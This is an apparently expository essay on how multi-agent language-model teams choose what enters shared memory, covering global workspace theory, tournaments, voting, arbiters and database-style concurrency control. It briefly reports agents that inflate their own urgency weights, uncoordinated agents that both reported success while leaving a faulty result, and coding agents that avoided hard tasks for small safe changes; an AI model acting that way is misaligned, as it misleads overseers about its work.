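Suppose that the shop's eight agents submit findings with weights 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and sit in that order. The finding with weight 8 has to win three matches. It first meets the 4 and wins with probability 8/12. It then carries a weight of 12 and meets the winner of the two 2s, which carries 4, so its chance is 12/16. In the final it carries 16 against 4, and its chance is 16/20. Its chance of winning all three is

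8/12 × 12/16 × 16/20 = 8/20 = 40%

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves the finding's weight divided by the total. If the agents' weights were in the order 8, 1, 1, 1, 4, 2, 2, 1, the product would be 8/9 × 9/11 × 11/20, which is also 40%. *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* states the general theorem that a chunk's chance of winning is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, regardless of its processor's position.

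The result depends on the winner taking over the loser's weight. If each finding kept only its own weight, the finding with weight 8 would win about 47% of the time in the first seating order and about 59% in the second, where its early opponents are weaker.

The random draw is also needed to keep a chunk's position from affecting its chance of winning. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) gives an example without the draw, in which the heavier chunk always wins its match and carries the combined weight forward. Four chunks have weights 3, 3, 1 and 4, in that order. One of the 3s wins its match on a tie-break and enters the final with 6. The 4 beats the 1 but enters with only 5, so the heaviest chunk loses because of its position.

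Blum and Blum give another reason for drawing the winner at random. If two chunks kept weights of 1,024 and 1,025 for a while, a machine that always favoured the heavier chunk would attend only to that one. With a random draw, each would get attention about half the time. They looked for ways to fix the version without chance and found them "frightfully complex".

In the shop's team, a report of the slow clock with weight 1 would have a 5% chance of winning each round. If the agent kept submitting it and the weights didn't change, it would have about an even chance of winning at least once in 14 rounds and a 90% chance in 45. A rule that always admitted the heaviest finding would never let the report in while heavier ones kept arriving. The drawback of a random draw is that one of the four weakest findings wins in a fifth of all rounds. This matters little in a machine that broadcasts about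 ten chunks a second, but a round of agent work can take minutes and cost money.

Because processors set their own weights, one that rated everything as urgent would win too often. If the agent with weight 8 claimed 16, its chance would go from 40% to 57%. To counter this, each processor in the machine has a learning rule that raises its weights when its chunk lost but turned out to be worth more than the winner, and lowers them when its chunk won but turned out to be worth less than one that lost. Language-model agents don't learn between turns, so a program would have to correct their weights, perhaps by keeping a multiplier for each agent. The broadcast would help, since the winning chunk also carries the total of all the weights, and every agent would see that the total was 20 and the average 2.5.

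A chunk stays in the workspace only if a processor submits it again and it wins again, so new chunks constantly replace old ones, including some that are stronger.

### One generator, a critic and a judge

Global Workspace Agents, the architecture in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, uses language models for the whole contest. Each cycle has five steps:

1. An attention agent reads the working memory and any message from the user, and searches the archive for up to three things worth recalling.
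2. A generator agent writes several candidate thoughts, each from a different angle. Its instructions say that contradictory perspectives are valuable.
3. A critic agent gives each candidate a whole-number score from −5 to +5 and a sentence or two of criticism.
4. A meta agent reads the candidates, scores and criticisms and picks one. It also decides whether to answer the user or keep thinking.
5. The program adds the winner to the working memory, which the agents read in the next cycle. The losing candidates are gone.

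The scores are only advisory. Shang wants the meta agent to weigh considerations that a score doesn't reflect, so it can choose a candidate that scored +2 over one that scored +4.

The contents of the workspace also affect the supply of candidates. Shang worries that the system will keep having the same thought, so the program measures how varied its recent winners are and adjusts the generator's temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is:

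T = T_base + α × e^(−βH)

H measures the variety of the winning thoughts and is zero when they all belong to the same cluster of meanings, while α and β set how strongly the program reacts. With a base temperature of 0.7, an α of 0.5 and a β of 1, the temperature would be 1.2 when H is zero and about 0.76 when the thoughts are spread evenly over eight clusters. A higher temperature makes the program more likely to generate unusual candidates, but it doesn't help them win.

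In Global Workspace Agents, candidates compete for one place per cycle, but a single generator writes them all at once from the same material. In global workspace theory, the competitors come from different specialists that have processed different things in parallel. Shang's general description is closer to the theory because agents decide for themselves when the broadcast needs their expertise and then submit proposals. In the algorithm, however, only the generator submits candidates, and the other agents have fixed jobs in a fixed order.

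The shop's eight agents could easily replace the generator, each submitting a finding from its own source. The report of the slow clock would then compete directly with the report of a failed payment, and the critic and meta agent could work as before. It is unknown whether either arrangement works well. Shang says that two identical agents answering each other soon stagnate but gives no data for this, and the paper contains no experiment on the architecture.

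### Votes on answers and votes on entry

Agents can also choose by voting, but they often vote on the team's answer rather than on what enters its memory. In Han and Zhang's blackboard system, a closing vote on the answer got 81.65% of the questions right, against 81.68% when the decider agent gave the answer where it could. Han and Zhang infer that the agents had usually agreed by the time they voted. That inference fits the general-knowledge questions, where all the agents agreed 89.8% of the time, better than the MATH problems, where they did so 29.4% of the time.

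Agents vote on entry before the program writes anything to the memory. Roitman lists a rule that requires k out of n agents to agree before a fact goes in. The listed alternatives are to weight agents by their confidence or to give one agent the authority to decide. Suppose five of the shop's eight agents have to agree, and each judges a finding correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. A true finding would then pass about 81% of the time and a false one about 6%, which makes the vote a useful filter against mistakes.

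Like an arbiter with a pass mark, however, a k-of-n rule doesn't make findings compete, because all eight can pass. The same is true of stricter admission rules. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared memory that holds each write in a staging area, together with its evidence, source and permissions, and admits it only after validation. This protects the team from a polluted tool result or another agent's half-finished note, but a valid write needn't be better than any other to be admitted.

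The rule also works against findings that only one agent can check. One agent looked at the server settings, and the other seven have no evidence about any clock. If they vote only for what they can confirm, the report fails seven votes to one. Such findings may be common. *Agentsensus* (2026) describes a shared memory for simulated characters in story worlds. The system merges different characters' accounts of the same event into a single entry, in one case combining ten, so it writes 22–44% fewer entries than the closest alternative. Even so, only 14–28% of its memories had more than one owner. If a team's findings were spread in the same way, a rule that required even two witnesses would exclude most of them. Merging keeps them because it combines accounts without making them compete.

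A vote does create a contest if the number of places is fixed. For example, each agent could vote for two findings, and the program could admit the two with the most votes. This is close to Baars's popularity contest and has the same difficulty, because agents can't support a finding they haven't read. All eight agents would have to read all eight proposals, 32,000 tokens in total, before any proposal entered the memory. In effect, the program would broadcast everything and then use the vote to decide what to keep, much like one of Baars's two proposed solutions. A program can remove the losing proposals completely by leaving them out of the agents' next context.

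### Eight votes from one model

The calculation for the five-of-eight rule assumed that the agents make mistakes independently. Eight copies of one model probably won't. A standard formula, which *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies to groups of related models, converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is the correlation between two voters' errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), then eight votes are worth about 3.3 independent votes at ρ = 0.2, 1.8 at ρ = 0.5, and 1.1 at ρ = 0.9. *Hidden Clones* considers giving each family of models a single vote, so that the largest family can't dominate. A team that runs entirely on one model would then have one vote.

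*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that when agents' votes are correlated, adding more agents cannot reduce the uncertainty below a certain level. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate that remains in a simplified model where a hidden factor affects every voter. If each voter is right 70% of the time and the hidden factor accounts for half of the variation between cases, even an unlimited number of voters would be wrong about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for one voter.

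Different models can also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them. A vote on entry could reject the report of the slow clock in the same way.

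Voting does help when the mistakes are random. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) discusses self-consistency, a method that takes several attempts from the same model and picks the most common answer. In a 2023 result, it raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points, which suggests that the attempts went wrong in different places. *Beyond Exponential Decay* also reports that voting adds less as a model improves. Voting helped less in Han and Zhang's comparison, where a plain majority vote averaged 60.6% over six sets of questions, barely above the 59.9% of a single Qwen model answering directly. On MATH it did worse than the single model, with 36.0% against 40.2%.

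Agents may also change their votes to match one another. Shang, citing earlier studies, says that groups of similar agents tend to favour conformity over criticism. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) raises the related problem that agents revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning. They can agree by coincidence in one round and disagree in the next, and a simple count can't distinguish this from stable agreement. If the program writes a finding accepted this way to the shared memory, all the agents read it as established, and their next votes become even less independent. Secret ballots would help with conformity but not with errors that come from the model itself.

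Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions with one right answer. Deciding which findings should enter shared memory is a different task, and votes on it could be more or less correlated. The shop's agents have read different material, which might make their votes more varied. But they would be judging the same eight proposals with the same model, so if the model tends to rate clocks as irrelevant, all eight agents could vote against the clock proposal.

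### What the arbiter reads

A single arbiter saves eight agents from each reading everything, but it still has to read all the proposals. Eight proposals take up 4,000 tokens, and a full memory of ten findings adds 5,000. If the arbiter can spare 20,000 tokens of its context window, it has room for 30 proposals alongside the memory. A team of 80 agents would produce too many, so context would again be the bottleneck, and something else would have to choose which proposals the arbiter read.

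The objection is weaker with eight agents. In global workspace theory, the bottleneck limits what is broadcast to all the modules, and an arbiter can read a proposal without broadcasting it. If the arbiter reads eight findings and passes on two, the team receives only those two, unless something from the losing proposals also gets through. Shang's meta agent writes a short reason for its choice, which could easily mention the losing proposals, but the algorithm adds only the winning thought to the working memory.

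A better reason to be uneasy about an arbiter is that much of the team's joint thinking could happen before the broadcast, in a context window that no specialist can read. The arbiter is a general-purpose model that sees every specialist's findings side by side, so it might be the only agent to notice that a slow clock would explain the payments with impossible times. Older descriptions of the workspace sometimes gave a similar role to a "central executive". Blum and Blum left it out of their machine because they thought it was ill-defined.

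The Conscious Turing Machine's tournament needs no overseer, because each match compares only two chunks. A team could copy this with language models as referees. Eight proposals need seven matches in three rounds, and each referee reads two proposals, or 1,000 tokens, plus the memory. Eighty proposals need 79 matches in seven rounds, but each referee still reads only two, so the context window no longer limits the number of proposals. But no referee would see all the proposals. The findings about the slow clock and the impossible times make most sense together, yet they could meet in the first round, and one would eliminate the other. The Conscious Turing Machine relies on later tournaments to bring related pieces together. If the impossible times won and were broadcast to every agent, the agent that knew about the clock could give its finding more weight and enter it again.

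*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes Memory-R1, in which only a manager agent may change the memory. This helps stop agents from writing facts that contradict each other, but findings compete for entry only if there are more of them than the manager has places for.

### Scoring the designs

| Condition | Competition function | With the top-50 refresh | Tournament | Global Workspace Agents | k-of-n vote |
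|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Yes. 50 places each time it runs. | Yes. 50 places in all. | Yes. One chunk at a time. | Yes. One thought per cycle. | No. Every finding can pass. |
| Rivalry | Yes, but perceptions have separate places | Yes | Yes | Only between one agent's candidates | No |
| Selection by content | Yes, if relevance takes account of the workspace | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, through the weights | Yes | Partly. Agents judge each finding separately. |
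| Common outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Displacement | No | Yes | Yes, though a weaker newcomer can also win | Only when a summary condenses old thoughts | No |

The entries for common outcome assume that the program copies the whole workspace or shared memory into every agent's window. The competition function with the top-50 refresh and the tournament both meet all five conditions, though the refresh version needs a relevance score that reflects what is already in the workspace. A vote for a fixed number of places would also meet them if items already in the memory were voted on again in each round.

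### Contests that someone wrote

Designers wrote the rules for all of these contests. In the brain, according to the neuronal version of the theory, the winner suppresses its rivals through neural activity, without a separate arbiter. Someone could object that a sorting rule only imitates this process.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't think it matters whether a contest for entry was written in code or evolved. They treat consciousness as a matter of what a system's parts do, and they expect that in a language agent it would depend on hard-coded rules for using the model. One of their arguments about a different requirement also applies here. VanRullen and Kanai want a workspace to have learned through training to translate between its modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond by imagining a machine that instantly assembles an exact duplicate of you from lifeless parts. The duplicate's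 brain has never been trained, but it would surely be conscious. If so, what matters is how a system works now, and a written contest is as good as an evolved one that works the same way.

The argument doesn't show that written contests work in the same way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a rival view on which entry might require a neural network with the brain's sudden jump in activity, or an attention system that has learned the way the brain's has. None of the designs in the table would qualify on that view. A reader who accepts their more abstract approach has less reason to object, although it oddly implies that sorting a list and keeping the top 50 counts as competition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would answer that competition is only one of several conditions.

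Written rules also build in their designers' choices. The Conscious Turing Machine has a constant, d, called its disposition, which sets how much the sign of a chunk's value matters:

weight = size of the value + d × value

When d is 0, good and bad news have equal chances. When d is 1, a chunk with a value of −5 has a weight of 5 − 5 = 0, so only good news can win. An arbiter told to prefer constructive findings could have a similar bias without its designer noticing. For example, it might reject a report that a server's clock is wrong, because the report isn't obviously constructive.

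The rules in these designs fix the number of places and how scores are counted, but they don't by themselves determine which finding wins. The scores come from a language model's judgement or, in the Conscious Turing Machine, from weights that the processors keep adjusting as they learn.

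## Locks, queues and conflicting writes

An arbiter can compare eight proposals only if the program holds them until all have arrived. But in many teams, agents write whenever they finish something instead of working in rounds, so two agents may try to change the same record at almost the same time. Database engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Their methods, called concurrency control, can make one write wait for another, fail or disappear. Most of these methods are meant to prevent work from being lost, though their effects look something like competition for a place.

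### How an update gets lost

Suppose the shop's team keeps one record of suspected causes, and agents change it by rewriting the whole text. Agents A and B both read the record when it lists only failed card payments. A adds a fault in the payment software's retry rule and saves. A minute later, B adds the slow clock and saves its own version. That version doesn't mention the retry rule because B never saw A's change, so A's finding is lost even though both agents did their jobs properly.

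Engineers call this a lost update. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace it and several other failures to agents reading and writing shared material at the same time. Another of these failures is the stale read. For example, one coding agent reads a file and starts writing a program that uses a function called f_A. Meanwhile, a second agent renames the function to func_A, and the first agent's program no longer works.

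Yang and colleagues think developers often blame poor communication for failures like these. They cite an audit that attributed 36.9% of multi-agent failures to misalignment between agents, and they trace those failures to stale reads and inconsistent state. But agents can also misunderstand one another without a timing conflict, so the share caused by stale reads and inconsistent state may be much smaller.

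An open board avoids lost updates as long as the program adds each message separately, because no agent rewrites another's text. Updates can be lost when agents edit the same memory block, summary or code.

### Five remedies

The oldest remedy is a lock, which lets only one agent write to a resource at a time. The agent takes the lock, reads the record, makes its change and releases the lock. Suppose all eight of the shop's agents try to add a finding at the same moment, and each holds the lock for 30 seconds. The second agent waits 30 seconds, the third waits 60, and the last waits 7 × 30 = 210. After four minutes, all eight findings are in the record. The lock delays seven of the findings but excludes none, and the order of entry does not depend on their content.

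Databases usually have two kinds of lock, a shared one for reading and an exclusive one for writing. This lets several agents read at once, but it can cause a deadlock. If two agents hold read locks on the same record and both try to write, each has to wait for the other to release its lock. The program has to cancel one agent's transaction.

Optimistic control does without waiting:

1. The agent reads the record and its version number.
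2. It works out its change.
3. The program accepts the write only if the version number is still the same.
4. If the number has changed, the agent reads the new version and tries again.

If the eight agents start together and each attempt takes 30 seconds, one write succeeds every 30 seconds and the remaining agents fail and retry. The team finishes in the same four minutes as with a lock, but makes 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 attempts to store eight findings.

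A versioned memory keeps old copies of the record, so an agent can keep reading a consistent copy while others write, and readers and writers don't block each other. The program still needs a separate rule for when two agents start from the same copy and both change it.

"Last write wins" is the simplest rule, because the program accepts every write and each one replaces the one before. If the record has room for one finding, only the last of eight writes survives, so timing decides which finding is kept. If the agents arrive in random order, the slow clock and the most trivial finding each have a 12.5% chance of surviving. In the weighted tournament, the clock had a 5% chance and the strongest finding had 40%. The order is unlikely to be random, though, because when agents start together, the slowest one writes last and its finding is kept.

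The fifth remedy, merging, tries to keep both changes. Git, the tool most programmers use to combine their work, can merge edits to different lines of a file and flags edits to the same lines. But it compares only text, and *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the merged program may not run. Some data types, such as a counter that adds up everyone's increments, have merge rules that always give the same result, but they work only where the order of the changes doesn't matter.

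### When one step takes minutes

All of these methods assume that a write follows quickly after the read it depends on. In a database, the two are typically microseconds or milliseconds apart. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model thinks for seconds to minutes between the read and the write, while the tool calls usually take milliseconds.

An agent that rewrites the record has to hold the lock while it thinks. If the shop's agents held it only while saving, the wait would be too short to notice, but each agent could overwrite changes made since it read the record, which is how A's finding disappeared. If each agent thinks for ten minutes, the last one waits 70 minutes. Optimistic control avoids the waiting, but its 28 failed attempts would throw away 4 hours and 40 minutes of work.

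Agents also read far more than they need. They search whole code repositories and list everything running on a system, so they either hold many locks or risk many conflicts. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent skims a log and another then adds a line to it. Under strict optimistic control, the first agent would have to start again, although nothing it relied on had changed.

Yang and colleagues conclude that whether locks or optimistic control works better depends on how often agents collide and how much work a retry takes. In one comparison they cite, coding agents working in separate copies of a project, with checks when the copies were merged, scored 63.3%. Agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, below the 57.2% of a single agent. Yang and colleagues also suggest telling an agent why its write failed, for instance by naming the function that another agent has changed, instead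 of only telling it to retry.

### Repairing conflicts in CoAgent

Lyu and colleagues develop that idea into CoAgent, a program that sits between agents and the systems they work on. It relies on the language model to judge whether a conflict matters and to repair only the affected work. It works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, the program ranks them. The final result should be the same as if they had run one after another in that order.
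2. When an agent reads something, the program shows it the value left by itself and the agents ranked before it, and hides changes by those ranked after it.
3. Writes take effect immediately, but each one comes with a stored method for undoing it.
4. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the program notifies the later agent, which decides whether its own work still stands and fixes what doesn't.
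5. If writes arrive out of order, the program undoes them and reapplies them in order, without asking a model.

An action that can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment, has to wait until all the earlier-ranked agents have finished.

CoAgent's ranking stops agents from correcting one another forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. If each responds to the other's changes, both numbers keep halving. In CoAgent, the first agent sets x to 4 and is never notified of changes to y. If the second agent has already set y to 4, it changes y to 2 when it is notified that x has changed, and then stops.

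Lyu and colleagues tested the system on a cluster, a group of machines that run a company's software together. An update had put a bad version on several services, and agent A had to repair them. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of those services, matching its current version. Without coordination, A listed the faulty services before the trial copy existed, and B copied the bad version before A fixed it. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still faulty.

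| Method | Time | Trial copy correct? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes |

With locks, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and B had to start again. With optimistic control, B finished its work but failed the final check, losing about 32 seconds of effort. With CoAgent, B received a notification when A repaired the service, then changed the version in its trial copy and kept everything else. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after A's write.

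Across ten such tasks, with ten trials each, uncoordinated agents got the right result 13% of the time. Compared with running the agents in turn, locks were 1.04 times as fast. Optimistic control was 0.93 times as fast and used 1.83 times as many tokens, while CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast and used 1.15 times as many tokens. CoAgent failed about 5% more often than running the agents in turn, because in five of the 100 trials an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered.

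These are good results, but every task involved only two agents, and the researchers designed the second agent's job to conflict with the first's. The tests don't show how well the method works with eight agents or with hundreds, where each write might set off many notifications.

When two agents in CoAgent set the same record to different values, the later-ranked agent's value normally stays. The program assigns the ranks before either agent writes, so the values don't compete on their content. CoAgent counts a run as successful if the agents might as well have taken turns, and an agent that takes its turn gets to write. Agents do consider the content of each other's changes, but only to decide whether their own work is still valid.

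### Lock files in coding teams

Two companies have described using locks in large coding teams. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Each session cost about $10 on average, so redoing one because of a conflict is not cheap.

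An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to choose another task. The lock covered only the task, so agents still often changed the same lines of code. Carlini says they could usually resolve these conflicts themselves.

The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. This was in effect one huge task, so every agent met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so that each agent had different files to fix.

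Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, had less success with locks. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a first design in which agents of equal status claimed tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Some agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without taking it. Lin says that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of "two or three". The longer follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, gives a range of one to three, which is a loss of 85% to 95% compared with twenty agents working separately. Neither account gives the measurements behind its figure.

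Cursor then tried optimistic control. It was more robust, but agents started to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. In the final design, planning agents create tasks and each worker completes one in its own copy of the code. This design reached about 1,000 saved changes per hour. For a time, an "integrator" agent checked and merged all the work. Lin removed it because hundreds of workers had to send their work through that one agent. The team now accepts some conflicting edits and fixes them later.

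A gate that everything must pass through is close to what global workspace theory requires. Cursor had good reason to remove its gate, since all the workers' code was supposed to be merged eventually and the gate only delayed that.

### The case for waiting

A defender of locks can point out that the human bottleneck also causes delays. When people have to respond to two things in quick succession, the second response comes late, an effect called the psychological refractory period. Dehaene and Naccache cite it as a sign of the workspace's limited capacity. According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, even pressing a button can delay a second response by half a second or more.

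The standard explanation divides each task into three stages: perceiving the stimulus, choosing a response and making the movement. Perception and movement can overlap with another task, but the brain can choose only one response at a time. Suppose perception takes 300 milliseconds, choosing takes 500 and moving takes 50, so either task alone takes 850. If the second stimulus appears 100 milliseconds after the first, the brain has perceived it 400 milliseconds after the first stimulus appeared, but is still choosing the first response until 800. The second task therefore waits 400 milliseconds and takes 1,250. If the second stimulus appears another 100 milliseconds later, the wait is 100 milliseconds shorter.

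A lock behaves the same way. In the simplest version of the model, tasks are also handled in order of arrival. *What Task Feature Determines the Dominant Task in Dual-Task Conditions?* found that when tasks came in a fixed order, people did better on the first one, regardless of what the tasks were. If the workspace works this way, letting one agent write at a time might seem to give a team all the competition it needs.

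Arrival order doesn't fully determine which task people do first. Sigman and Dehaene (2006), in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, asked people to judge whether a number was larger than 45 and whether a tone was high or low. The order and timing of the number and tone varied unpredictably, and people could answer in either order. When the two appeared together, the responses came within 150 milliseconds of each other in only 0.8% of trials, so people were almost always doing one task and then the other. They answered the tone first only about a third of the time, and the tone had to come about 100 milliseconds before the number for people to answer each first equally often. Even when the stimuli were up to 300 milliseconds apart, people often answered the later one first.

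Part of the reason was how quickly people perceived each stimulus. Spelling the number out as a word slowed the number task by 86 milliseconds, but shifted the point at which either task was equally likely to go first by only 38. Sigman and Dehaene concluded that the brain makes a noisy, biased decision about which task goes first. It can also follow a plan, since people can answer in a fixed order when told to.

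The bottleneck can also shut things out altogether. In the attentional blink, people see two targets flashed in quick succession and often miss the second. Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying attentional blink and psychological refractory period*, found that the same stimuli could produce a delay on one trial and a miss on another. Early visual processing was identical in both cases, but later activity in the frontal cortex was delayed when the response was delayed and absent when people missed the target. Marti and colleagues think both effects come from similar stages of cortical processing.

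A lock reproduces the delay in responding to a second stimulus, but never the failure to respond to it. That may be partly because people in refractory-period experiments are told to respond to both stimuli, much as a lock's designer wants every write to go through. In ordinary life, the second stimulus may be gone before the brain is free to deal with it.

The two tasks also affect each other more than two agents in a queue do. *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference* reports that they run in parallel for several hundred milliseconds. After about 500 milliseconds they "repel each other", so that processing gets shorter for the first task and gets longer or starts later for the second. An agent waiting for a lock does not shorten the work of the agent that holds it.

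### Queues that take account of content

Like the arbiter that admits two findings a round, a queue delays findings but loses them only if they arrive faster than it can admit them and expire while they wait. Suppose the shop's record admits one finding every 30 seconds, and each of the eight agents produces one per three-minute round. The queue admits six findings per round and leaves two waiting. After ten rounds, 20 findings are waiting and a new one faces a ten-minute wait. If findings expire after ten minutes, the team will then lose about two per round. A queue that runs in order of arrival also admits a trivial finding before a crucial one that arrived later.

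A priority queue admits the highest-scoring finding next, so the findings that expire while waiting are the lowest-scoring ones. Rescoring the queue whenever the record changes would give the report of the slow clock a chance to move up before it expires.

Engineers usually worry that low-priority items in such a queue will never get a turn. A common solution is to raise an item's priority as it waits. In a workspace this is counterproductive, because it pushes the queue back towards order of arrival.

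A merge that considers content would help when findings contradict each other. If one agent writes that a server's clock is slow and another writes that it is correct, a text merge could keep both statements, while an arbiter could compare the evidence and keep one. The two findings would then compete for entry, but findings about different subjects would not.

The most direct solution is a capped memory that evicts the lowest-scoring finding, but it needs concurrency control if agents can write at any time. Suppose the memory can hold one finding, and the current one scores 4. One agent has a finding that scores 8 and another has one that scores 6. Both read the memory and decide to replace the 4. If the 8 arrives first and the 6 second, the weaker finding replaces the stronger one. A version check prevents this by rejecting a write if the memory has changed since the agent read it. The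 second write fails, and the agent reads the 8 and drops its own finding.

| Condition | Lock on an open board | Last write wins, one place | Priority queue | One place, higher score wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Of time only. Every finding gets in. | Yes | Only if findings expire while others keep arriving | Yes |
| Rivalry | For earlier turns only | Yes. Each write removes the one before. | For earlier turns, and for entry if findings expire | Yes |
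| Selection by content | No | No. Timing decides. | Yes, if the program rescores findings as the record changes | Yes, if the scores take account of what the team already knows |
| Common outcome | Only trivially. Nothing has been selected. | Yes | Yes, once findings expire | Yes |
| Displacement | No | By later findings, not stronger ones | Only of findings still waiting | Yes |

The entries for common outcome assume that all the agents read the record at the same point. If the program replaces the finding several times a minute, an agent that reads it after the third write gets a different winner from one that reads it after the eighth. Yang and colleagues describe a barrier that prevents this by keeping every agent from starting the next round until all have finished the current one. Seven agents may then have to wait for the slowest.

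## Tests for competition in a running team

A team can have a rule for choosing findings without any competition between them. If an arbiter can admit two findings per round and the agents never offer more than two, it rejects nothing. An arbiter that always picks the first proposal it reads does reject findings, but regardless of their content. Either arbiter could have the same design document as one that works properly, so telling them apart requires running the team, changing what the agents offer and recording which findings enter the shared memory.

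### Scoring the design

Reading the design is still the quickest check, and *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) offers a method for it. The preprint, from January, lists six markers of a workspace:

1. Several processes can write to a shared state, several can read it, and it feeds at least two functions, such as planning and reporting.
2. The processes contribute independently, rather than as stages of one pipeline.
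3. Something selects what enters, and whatever it leaves out has no comparable influence in that cycle.
4. Only a fixed number of items can enter per cycle, and an overloaded system drops items by priority.
5. Contents persist, and the system revises them selectively.
6. The system's goal affects what enters and which action follows.

A rater scores each marker from absent to strong and states their confidence in the score. The third and fourth markers come closest to competition for entry. The preprint gives no credit for "last write wins" as selection, or for truncation and queues as limits on capacity, so neither a full context window nor a lock would score well.

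The preprint scores five designs based on global workspace theory. These are its ratings for the two markers closest to competition:

| Design | How contents get in | Selection | Capacity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindOS | A central memory combines the modules' results into a plan | Strong | Partial |
| Sibyl | A jury of debating models curates rival proposals | Partial | Weak |
| MAGUS | A search keeps the best few candidates | Strong | Strong |
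| CogniPair | The most salient module wins each cycle | Strong | Strong |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's language agent | The competition function fills a set number of places | Strong | Strong |

The last row shows the method's main weakness. The rubric requires evidence that holds up "across multiple paradigms and perturbations" for a strong rating. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's agent scored strong on all six markers, even though it is a proposal in a philosophy paper and there was nothing to perturb. The preprint also acknowledges that all five designs set out to copy the theory, so their high scores are weak evidence about agent teams in general.

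Someone who only reads a system's design can also miss a limit that nobody wrote down. The preprint rated the models behind GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek weak on capacity because nothing in the standard architecture fixes how many items can enter. Later in 2026, Gurnee and colleagues measured a limited capacity in Claude's J-space, the set of representations that the model is ready to put into words. The rating may still be right, since the marker requires an explicit rule, but finding that kind of limit requires measuring the trained system.

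### Two tests for a single model

Dehaene and Naccache proposed two experiments to test whether contents compete to enter the J-space. In the first, an experimenter shows the model an image at low contrast and raises the contrast in steps. If entry is all-or-none, the early layers should respond a little more at each step, while the J-space should stay inactive until the contrast reaches some threshold and then switch on.

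They also suggest holding the image exactly at the threshold and repeating the run many times, because averages can be misleading. The J-space's average activity would be 50% if it switched fully on in half the runs and stayed off in the rest, or if the image entered at half strength every time. The runs would form two clusters in the first case and one in the second. A language model computes essentially the same internal activity whenever it gets the same input, so the experimenter would have to add random noise to the image to get any spread.

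The second experiment gives the model two concepts at once. If both need the same limited space, holding one should make it harder for the other to enter, much as people respond more slowly to the second of two stimuli presented in quick succession.

Gurnee and colleagues then added results that fall short of both experiments, and Dehaene and Naccache give no figures for them. The J-space quickly settled on one reading of ambiguous input, which looks like a contest between interpretations, but the test didn't increase the strength of the evidence in steps, so it doesn't establish a threshold. Arithmetic performance dropped moderately while the model held a concept in mind, but this could come from any resource the two tasks share. Better evidence would be that the second concept tends to be missing from the J-space on trials where the first is present.

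The experiment with image contrast now looks feasible, because Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the method for reading the J-space to models that take both images and text. In one test they asked 100 questions and supplied the evidence in an image, in a sentence, in both or in neither. For a question about a skateboarding move, the word "grind" ranked ninth in the model's vocabulary with no evidence and first with evidence in any form. But the evidence was either present or absent, so the test doesn't give a curve of rank against strength of evidence.

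Sudden entry is trivial in a team of programs, but changing one thing in steps and watching how it affects entry is still useful.

### Shrinking the workspace

Researchers have more control over small networks that they train themselves. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced the pairwise connections between a network's modules with a shared channel of limited bandwidth, so the modules had to compete for access. They concluded that the limit encourages modules to specialise and helps otherwise independent modules to synchronise. Much later work on trained workspaces likewise compares performance with and without the workspace, which can show that a workspace helps but not what the competition contributes.

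Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, varied the capacity of a shared workspace. Small software agents moved around a five-by-five grid. Early in each episode they saw two cues, a colour and a type of object, and later had to report both. The cues could reach the rest of the network only through the workspace, which had four slots, each holding 16 numbers. Phua trained 20 copies of the agent and then removed slots.

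With four slots, the agents got both reports right in 99.5% of episodes. With two slots they did so in 28.1%, and with none in 0%. Phua also trained a decoder to read the stimulus from the agents' internal activity when they weren't allowed to report it. In a smaller trial with five copies, the decoder did about equally well with one to four slots, and no better than chance with none. So the agents' reports became less accurate gradually as slots were removed, but the stimulus could still be decoded as long as one slot remained.

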